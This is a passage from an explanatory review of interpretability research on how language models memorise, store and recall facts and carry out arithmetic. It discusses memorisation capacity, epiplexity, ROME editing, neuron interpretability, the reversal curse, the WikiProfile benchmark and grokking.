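Their work on related facts is more relevant to the difference between storing answers and learning rules. In one set, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, so half the facts followed from the other half. With 360 facts or more, a model needed less width to learn this set than to learn a set of unrelated facts. This was true only when the researchers tuned the training thoroughly. When they adjusted just two settings, the related facts needed as wide a model as the unrelated ones. So a model may not find a shorter description of the facts even when one exists.

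*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model. This may be below the adapter's true capacity. In some other runs, the adapter became better at predicting random strings in general, including new ones, but the measured figure was zero because the adapter had not memorised any particular string well enough to count.

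*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Some other results are lower. Song and Ye measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in their small models, and Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 for random binary strings, some of which appeared far more often than others. Together, the studies imply that a model with 8 billion parameters holds between half a gigabyte and nearly four. The architecture, the length of training and the definition of a memorised item all affect the result, so no single figure is a fixed property of transformers.

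Nguyen and colleagues also found that models get better at memorising with practice. Partway through training, they replaced every string with a new random one. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer models could learn some of the new 100-bit strings after seeing them once. The old strings could not have helped to predict the new ones, so the models must have learned something about how to memorise. Even a model trained only on random strings can gain a general ability that a count of its stored strings would not measure.

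### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure such learnable structure. Their measure takes account of how much computation the learner can do, which Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity both ignore. Consider every program that can assign a probability to a dataset *X* within a time limit *T*. Let P* be the one that minimises the description length:

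|P| + E[log₂(1/P(*X*))]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average cost of the data given the program, where E means an average over the datasets that the source could produce. Finzi and colleagues then treat the two parts of the best description separately:

- epiplexity: S_T(*X*) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(*X*) = E[log₂(1/P*(*X*))]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can usefully extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it. If a source fills in the addition table at random, the best program is a very short one that gives every answer the same probability, so almost all of the 60,600 bits count as time-bounded entropy. For the true sums, the best program is the short one for addition, and both quantities are small. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts the data much better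 than a short one can.

The time limit matters because some data look random only to a learner that cannot do enough computation. Computers produce "random" numbers by running a short program on a short secret starting value. With unlimited time, a learner could try every starting value and reproduce the whole sequence. Cryptographers believe that no practical program can predict the output of a well-designed generator, so to any practical learner that output is almost purely random.

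Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 cells, each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained transformers to predict the row 48 steps later. Under one rule, the models learned quickly and little randomness remained, so entropy and epiplexity were both small. Under another, the models made no progress, so entropy was high but there was almost no epiplexity. A third rule produced shapes that moved and collided in partly predictable ways. The models kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was much higher. All three rules are equally short, so their length does not explain the difference.

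### Estimating epiplexity from loss curves

Nobody can search every possible program, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks instead. A network's loss is the average number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data. For the simpler of their two estimates, they count the bits needed to encode each piece just before the network trains on it, then subtract the bits the final network would need for the same piece. The total is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 7 bits per answer to 1 over a million answers, the estimate is 3 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the curve stays flat, and for simple data, because the curve drops at once.

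To estimate epiplexity itself, they repeat this for networks of different sizes and training lengths and choose the shortest total description that fits within the computing limit. This method is approximate. A stricter one, usually 2 to 10 times slower, counts the bits needed to guide a second network through training on examples that the first network generates. The simpler method typically gives estimates several times larger, but the two tend to rank datasets similarly. The estimates are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for measuring exactly how many bits of skill a network has. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives a signal that could guide training directly and be computed for each batch of data with little compute.

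### The AlphaZero puzzle

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games, and became stronger than any human player. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and the training program is also short, but the trained network has tens of millions of weights. By Kolmogorov's measure, AlphaZero still learned almost nothing. The network can contain hardly more information than the rules, the training program and any random starting values, because anyone could rerun the training with these and get the same network.

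Finzi and colleagues answer that the short description is useful only to someone with enough computing power to run it. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by checking every possible continuation. No real player can do this, so a strong player needs knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. Training produces this knowledge over thousands of hours of computing, and the network can then use it quickly.

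Another of their experiments with rows of cells illustrates how calculation can replace stored structure. For models that predicted the final row directly, training had to capture more and more about the moving shapes. With enough computing power, models did better by working through the intermediate rows using the basic rule. The estimated epiplexity then dropped sharply, because better prediction required less stored structure.

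The answer to the puzzle is persuasive, but Finzi and colleagues do not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, and the number of weights does not show how much information is in them. The mathematical support is also limited. They prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the proof guarantees only logarithmic growth with the size of the data, which they note is far slower than the growth they see in some natural data.

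### Whether skill counts as information

Epiplexity counts skill as information. A method that helps a learner predict data within its time limit lengthens the best program, even if a slower, shorter program could do the same. But the number of bits does not measure how good the skill is. The column program uses fewer than 500 bits and adds numbers perfectly, while a network with far more information in its weights may still get carries wrong.

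Epiplexity separates what is worth learning from what is not. It does not separate skills from facts either, because both general procedures and arbitrary facts can be worth learning. Suppose the same random addition table appears a thousand times in a dataset. Putting it in the program takes 60,600 bits once and saves that amount 999 times, so the whole table now counts as structure. Someone's date of birth would also count if it appeared often enough.

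It also doesn't show what the learned structure is useful for. Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of chess games, with the final position either before or after the list of moves. Putting the position first made the moves harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity, perhaps because the models had to learn more about the board. After further training, these models were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, but only about as good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task, because what a model has learned may be irrelevant to it. A measure of usefulness for one task would have to refer to that task. One measure that does is the length of the shortest program that adapts a trained model to the task.

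## How facts are stored, retrieved and sometimes not recalled

A count of bits measures how much information a model's weights hold, but it doesn't show where the model stores a particular fact or how it retrieves that fact. Researchers have studied both questions with simple sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". They give a model the first five words and trace how "Paris" becomes the most probable next token.

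### From "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris"

A model might receive "Eiffel" as three tokens, "E", "iff" and "el", none of which has much to do with towers. In the first few blocks, attention layers move information from these tokens to the last token of the name, "Tower". The activations there come to represent the Eiffel Tower rather than towers in general.

MLP layers then add attributes such as Paris, France, iron and Gustave Eiffel to the activations at "Tower". Each position receives information only from earlier positions, so these activations are the same whether the sentence continues with "is in" or "was built by". The model therefore cannot yet select the relevant attribute.

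The words "is in" indicate that the relation is location. After that information reaches the last position, attention layers in later blocks move the matching attribute there from "Tower", and the model assigns "Paris" a high probability.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out most of this sequence in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They blocked attention between chosen positions, a few layers at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Information about the relation reached the last position in earlier layers than information about the subject. When they cancelled the contributions of early MLP layers, far fewer attributes appeared at the subject's last token.

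### MLP layers as keys and values

The idea that MLP layers supply the attributes goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), by Geva, Schuster and colleagues. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) They pointed out that the calculation in such a layer resembles a lookup:

MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ f(*k*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

Here *x* is the list of activations entering the layer, and the sum runs over the layer's neurons. Each neuron has two lists of weights, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. The product *k*ᵢ · *x* measures how well the key matches the activations, and the function f turns negative matches into zero or something close to it. If a neuron's key matches "Eiffel Tower" with a score of 4, the neuron adds about four times its value to the activations, which might raise the probability of "Paris". A neuron with a score of −3 adds almost nothing.

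Geva, Schuster and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, found the training passages that activated each one most strongly, and asked people to look for patterns in those passages. People found at least one pattern for every sampled neuron. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

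An MLP layer is still quite unlike the addition table because it adds up thousands of partial matches, while the table returns only the row that matches exactly. The formula also fits every MLP layer of this type, including one that helps to carry a digit in a sum. Calling the layer a memory is therefore an interpretation that needs evidence beyond the formula.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

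In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured how much individual activations contribute to GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. They ran the model on a factual sentence and saved its activations. They then ran it with random noise added to the subject's name, which usually disrupted the answer, and repeated the noisy run with one saved activation restored. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came through MLP layers.

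They then tried to change facts by rewriting one matrix in one of these layers, a method they named ROME. Let *a* be the list of neuron activations in the layer at "Tower", and let W be the matrix that holds all the neurons' values, so that the layer's output is W*a*. Suppose an output *v* would make the model answer "Rome". The simplest change that produces it is:

W_new = W + (*v* − W*a*)*a*ᵀ / (*a*ᵀ*a*)

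Multiplying W_new by *a* gives exactly *v*. For another subject with activations *b*, the output shifts by (*v* − W*a*) times (*a* · *b*)/(*a* · *a*). This shift is zero if the two patterns don't overlap, and it grows as they overlap more. Editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower can therefore change the output for similar subjects too, and ROME adjusts the formula to limit this. The edited model also placed the tower in Rome in reworded sentences. Budding cites this kind of evidence for a shared mechanism.

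*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the natural conclusion that the fact had been in that layer. If tracing finds where a fact is, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effects. Hase and colleagues found almost no such relation. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing results for the fact in question.

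One likely reason is that every block adds its results to a running sum. A large enough contribution towards "Rome" from one layer can outweigh contributions towards "Paris" from several others, so a successful edit does not show where the old fact was stored. Tracing has a different weakness, which is that restoring an activation shows that information about the subject passes through that point, but the information may have come from the weights of earlier layers.

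Later work gave attention layers a larger role. Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that some attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raised the probability of things connected with the Colosseum, while others raised the probability of countries in general. Both effects raised the probability of "Italy", making it the most probable answer. On this account, no single component has to contain the whole fact.

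Edits also tend to miss what follows from the new fact. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, should also place it in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested for such consequences with 5,000 edits. Methods that changed the weights often got the model to give the new fact but not its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. The models could often reason from a fact they had just read, but not from the same fact edited into their weights. Ryle would have called this museum-possession, which means having a fact without being able to use it.

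The failure has two possible explanations. The model may store "in Paris" and "in France" separately, so that changing one does not change the other. Or the edit may produce an answer without making the connections that ordinary training would have made. Models do work out some implied facts while producing an answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of neurons that carry intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and showed that adjusting them could steer the model's answer. In cases like these, the model uses a procedure to combine stored links, so editing one link should affect the conclusion, provided that the procedure uses the edited version.

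### What single neurons contribute

Even if a fact isn't stored in one place, its parts might be readable. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted this, because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Their main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this was mostly a mistake.

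The essay reinterprets a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape they share. Other neurons seem to expand what they detect as they learn. One in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The poles are a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately. They matter because newer models multiply two matches in each neuron instead of using one:

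MLP(*x*) = Σᵢ f(*g*ᵢ · *x*)(*u*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

The second match can be negative, so the same neuron can add its value in one context and subtract it in another.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The 90% isn't directly comparable with the 1.7% of neurons that a project Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret in 2023, because that project studied a different model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a new estimate of about 70% for GPT-2 XL, from a random sample of 500 neurons. The increase from 1.7% to 70% is large, but some of it may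 come from a change of standard as well as from better tools.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about meaning. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

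A larger model can need a smaller share of its neurons but a greater number of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for every token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold.

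The work most directly relevant to facts is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output (*v*ᵢ in the formula). In a version of Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. From its inputs alone, this neuron seems to mix computing and religion, but its output is the same in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

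They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This partly supports the older key-value account, since the contributions to a fact can be read and look like attributes. But each unit is a concept, such as "John", that contributes to many facts, and each fact draws on many units. Switching off one neuron may therefore slightly weaken several facts without removing any of them, unlike deleting a row of the addition table.

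### Facts that run in one direction

The key-value account also helps to explain why a model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. Even if the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" match keys whose values add "Paris", the token "Paris" may not match keys whose values add "Eiffel Tower". Recalling the fact in reverse would require a separate link.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. They trained models further on invented facts, such as Uriah Hawthorne being the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the training sentences gave the description before the name, GPT-3 could supply the name for 96.7% of the descriptions, but when given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. Models could answer in either direction when the sentence was in the prompt,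 so they could understand the relation both ways but could not get from the name to the description using only their weights.

The same paper also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. This result is harder to interpret than the one with invented facts, because the web has far more text about the celebrities than about their parents, and a rare name may be a poor cue for recalling any fact, whichever way the question runs.

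The reversal curse is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores facts as propositions. "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" and "*Abyssal Melodies* is by Uriah Hawthorne" express the same proposition, and a person who knew one could normally use the other. These models stored something closer to a link from a cue to a response.

### Encoding and recall in WikiProfile

A wrong answer can mean that a model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by testing behaviour alone, since outsiders cannot inspect the weights of most leading models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

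An automated process, run mainly by Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose facts that a reader could not guess and that would not change over time. It wrote ten questions for each fact and used web searches to reject any question with more than one possible answer. If one question failed, the process dropped the fact. The researchers then checked the remaining facts by hand and removed fewer than 2%.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the fact is in the weights at all. Both give the model the original Wikipedia text leading up to the answer, typically about 100 words, to recreate the conditions in which the fact probably appeared in training. In one, the model completes the sentence, and in the other, it answers a direct question that replaces the unfinished sentence.

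Another four test knowledge without the surrounding text. Two are differently worded direct questions, such as where Oasis played its first gig. The other two reverse the question and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to each question from each of 13 models, and another model graded them. A question's grade is the share of correct answers among those that the grader could mark as right or wrong:

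*g*(*q*) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

The two main definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for every one of the four knowledge questions.

A model with eight gradable answers to a question passes if at least five are right. The researchers ran the knowledge questions with and without "thinking", in which a model produces intermediate text before its final answer. They never allowed thinking on the encoding questions, because a model might then work out a fact it had not stored.

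The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of them (the paper also gives this range as 26–34%). With thinking, they failed to recall 11% to 12%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the model with one billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. As the models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

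Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones, even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Reversing the question also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

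In models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is surprising, because recalling where Oasis first played needs no chain of reasoning. Calderon and colleagues prefer the explanation that thinking helps a model find what it has stored. They rejected the possibility that thinking merely made the answers more varied, so that one was more likely to be right, because repeated answers became more consistently correct. They also doubt that the models were deducing the answers, since thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of facts that were not encoded. Their preferred explanation would fit the key-value account, because each related name the model writes gives its MLP layers another set of activations to match.

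The comparison with unencoded facts is weaker than it looks, however, because a model that encodes 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts leaves only about 40 to 110 unencoded. Those facts are also probably harder in general, so thinking might help less with them even if it worked mainly by deduction.

### "Some context" and "every context"

A model passes the encoding test if it answers at least one of two questions correctly, with the original text to help it. To pass the knowledge test, it must answer all four questions correctly. These different thresholds would produce some gap between the two results even if every question were equally hard.

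Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each question, and passing one does not affect its chance of passing another. A model with a 95% chance on popular facts and an 85% chance on rare ones would get these results:

| Facts | Chance of passing each question | Encoded (at least one of two) | Known (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 95% | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| Rare | 85% | 97.8% | 52.2% |

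The model's chance of answering each question correctly is ten points lower for rare facts, but the gap is only two points for encoding and 29 points for knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro's results show a similar pattern. The definitions also magnify the effect of thinking. If thinking raised the chance of a correct answer on rare facts from 85% to 95%, the share of facts known would rise from 52.2% to 81.5%, and about 61% of the previously unknown facts would count as recovered.

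Real questions about one fact are not independent, and a model probably tends to get two wordings of the same question both right or both wrong. If it always did, it would know 90% of the popular facts and 72% of the rare ones, still a gap of 18 points. Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold for thresholds other than 0.5, but changing the threshold does not remove the difference between "some" and "every".

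The choice of definitions therefore affects how large the recall problem looks and accounts for some of the contrast between popular and rare facts, but it probably does not account for the whole problem. GPT-5 failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded even when the questions were direct. It could nearly always produce the answer when given a passage of Wikipedia, but noticeably less often when given only the question.

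It is less certain that the passage only helps the model retrieve the fact, because it also narrows down the possible answers. A model with a vague association between Oasis and a Manchester club might answer correctly with the passage but not without it. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, but a passage can make an answer easier to guess even when it isn't enough on its own.

The multiple-choice results raise a similar doubt. Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in this format, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. But a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk includes "Oasis" among the options. A model with only the forward link, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, might therefore choose the right band by checking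 that option against the question. The result shows that the information needed to recognise the answer is available, but not that there is a link from the club to the band.

### Facts a model ranks correctly but does not state

Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to use a model's activations. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues collected up to 1,000 answers to each question from three open models, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They then measured how often some method of scoring gave the correct answer the higher score:

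*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Gekhman and colleagues compared scores available from outside a model, such as the probability it gives to an answer, with scores from a probe trained on its activations. They graded each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. If a question has 10 correct and 90 incorrect answers, there are 900 pairs, and a method that ranks 720 of them correctly gets 0.8. The internal scores did better for all three models, by a relative 40% on average. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the others even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

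They call the difference hidden knowledge. Recognising an answer is again easier than producing it, but the researchers again have to supply the correct answer first. Probes in general might also learn something from their own training that the model does not use. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the model may fail to recall much of this knowledge only when asked certain questions, and that it would recall it in a context closer to the training text.

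Training meant to remove facts from a model can reduce its access to them while leaving the information in place. Developers sometimes train models to "unlearn" hazardous material, such as methods for cyberattacks, and judge the result by how far test scores fall. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models trained this way. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so a low score was poor evidence that the facts were gone.

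### Whether knowing a fact comes in degrees

The WikiProfile results suggest that a language model can come close to partly knowing a fact, which Ryle thought nobody could do. His example was the fact that Sussex is an English county. A model might name the Boardwalk in six answers out of eight, answer direct questions but not reverse ones, or succeed only after several hundred tokens of thinking. Reliability, range and the amount of computation needed are the usual measures of graded competence, and all of them apply here, so in this respect recalling a fact looks much like adding two numbers.

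The main reply is that these are degrees of access, not of storage. A library either owns a book or does not, even if readers often fail to find it because the catalogue lists it under only one title. Likewise, the model either has the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk or does not, and questions vary in how well they lead to it. Thinking can produce the answer without any change to the weights, which supports this reply, as do the unlearning results.

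The analogy with a library catalogue fits a database better than a transformer, which has no index separate from its contents. Researchers have built models with a separate lookup memory, but in an ordinary transformer the keys that respond to "Oasis" and the values that add "Boardwalk" are both part of the weights. If a model can recall the club from the band but not the band from the club, that could count as a failure of access, because the answer is somewhere in the weights, or as a failure of storage, because the connection from the club to the band is not. The classification depends partly on which questions an investigator thinks the stored fact should answer.

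Storage can also come in degrees. A model recalls a fact by summing many neurons' contributions, and that sum can favour the answer "Boardwalk" slightly or overwhelmingly. By Morris and colleagues' measure, the more a model raises the answer's probability, the more bits it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li found that how often the fact appeared in training also matters.

Even so, degrees of recall differ from degrees of skill at addition. A model that is poor at adding can improve its method and then get sums right that it has never seen. Better recall only brings out more of what the weights already hold. The name in the Oasis example is an arbitrary fact, so no amount of skill would let the model work it out if nothing in training had pointed to it.

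## How models carry out procedures: the case of arithmetic

A model can only recall where Oasis played its first gig, but it can work out a sum that never appeared in its training text. Researchers have looked inside several models to find out how, and they understand the method best in small networks that do only one kind of addition.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap round at 12. In this system 47 + 85 is 19, because 132 is 19 more than 113. They trained the network on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too.

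The network adds by treating numbers as positions on a circle. If a full turn stands for 113, then 47 is a turn of 149.7 degrees and 85 is a turn of 270.8 degrees. Together they make 420.5 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60.5 degrees, the position of 19. The network doesn't have to subtract 113 separately, because going past a full turn has the same effect.

Each position is a pair of coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry:

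cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the frequency *k* is the number of times the positions go round the circle as the numbers run from 0 to 113. With *k* = 1, the coordinates of 47 are −0.864 and 0.504, and those of 85 are 0.014 and −1.000. The first identity gives 0.492 and the second gives 0.871, which are the coordinates of 19.

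The last step gives every possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The right answer, 19, scores 1, but with *k* = 1 its neighbours 18 and 20 score 0.998, which is too close to distinguish reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, 19 would score 5, while 18 and 20 would score about −2. Each frequency still gives some wrong answers a score near 1, but the other frequencies bring their totals down. For example, frequency 14 gives the wrong answer 27 a score of 0.998, but frequency 35 gives it −0.99.

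Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and then interfered with the calculation, because correct answers alone could not have revealed this method. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, but removing everything except the five improved them, cutting the loss by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

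### From memorised sums to a general method

The network did not start with this method. It soon got all its training sums right, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low. That accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The test scores suggest a sudden change, but the method had been forming for thousands of passes. Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back to earlier versions and measure two things:

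- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the circle method improves.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when those frequencies are missing. It rises as the network relies less on memorised answers.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the loss on new sums hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which pushes all weights towards zero during training. The circle method needs less total weight than the memorised answers, so weight decay favours it once it works. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks did not grok.

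For thousands of passes, then, the network contained both a table of answers and a partly built procedure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise analyses this kind of network as a memorising circuit plus a generalising one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call the end result "principled understanding", because a single rule has replaced a collection of separate facts. They cite evidence that a network's complexity, by measures such as description length, grows while the network memorises and shrinks just as the network begins to generalise.

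However, this is a toy case: the network has one layer and one task, and the researchers could list every possible input. Unlike the toy task, ordinary addition does not wrap around, so a language model also has to get the size of the answer right. Even on the toy task, some transformers learn a different method, known as the "Pizza" algorithm.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary arithmetic in four language models with 6 to 70 billion weights. In the version of Llama 3 they examined most closely, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the right answer kept 96% of its strength on their measure.

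About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough. They fit the key-value description of factual recall, except that their keys match numerical patterns instead of names. One neuron fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to particular last digits or to two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call these rules heuristics, and their sorting program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

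A single rule of this kind can't determine the answer to a sum, but a few together can. For 47 + 85, suppose that some neurons make answers between 125 and 140 more likely, and others make answers ending in 2 more likely. The only answer in both groups is 132.

To test whether the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. On the sums that the rule covered, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, which was more than it fell on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum did far more damage. (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) adds that removing such neurons harms arithmetic much more than many other abilities.)

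The model had relevant rules even for the sums it got wrong. On average, these sums had slightly more matching neurons than the sums it got right, but those neurons raised the right answer's score by less. The rules also built up gradually during the training of Pythia-6.9B, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism, whereas the small network memorised first. However, the comparison began only at the earliest saved version that was already good at arithmetic, so it could have missed an earlier phase of memorising.

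Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of sums. They acknowledge that people chose the categories, so the neurons may be organised in a different way that nobody thought to look for.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how models represent numbers. In GPT-J, the activations for a number fit a shape they call a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, which gives the number's size, with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On the circle with a period of 10, for example, all numbers ending in 7 share a position.

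They propose that the model adds by turning these circles, much as the small network does. For 47 + 85, the circle with a period of 10 ends up at 2, the one with a period of 100 at 32, and the line puts the answer around 130. Attention heads first move the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the answer, and later layers turn it into a token.

To test the representation, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced the activations at that number. Inserting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting values from the helix formula, which has only nine terms, raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. Using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The researchers also described the inputs to the most important 1% of neurons with formulas based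 on the helix, which preserved roughly 75% of the performance obtained with the real inputs.

This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the circles, but weaker evidence about how it adds with them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that multiplies sines and cosines. The helix for the answer also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they studied, and they accept that the addition method they propose could be one of several that the models use.

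### Two paths through 36 + 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and then followed the connections between the active features.

As Beckmann and Queloz summarise the result, one mechanism estimates that the sum is near 92 while others determine its final digits. The last digit comes from a feature that works much like an entry in a table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

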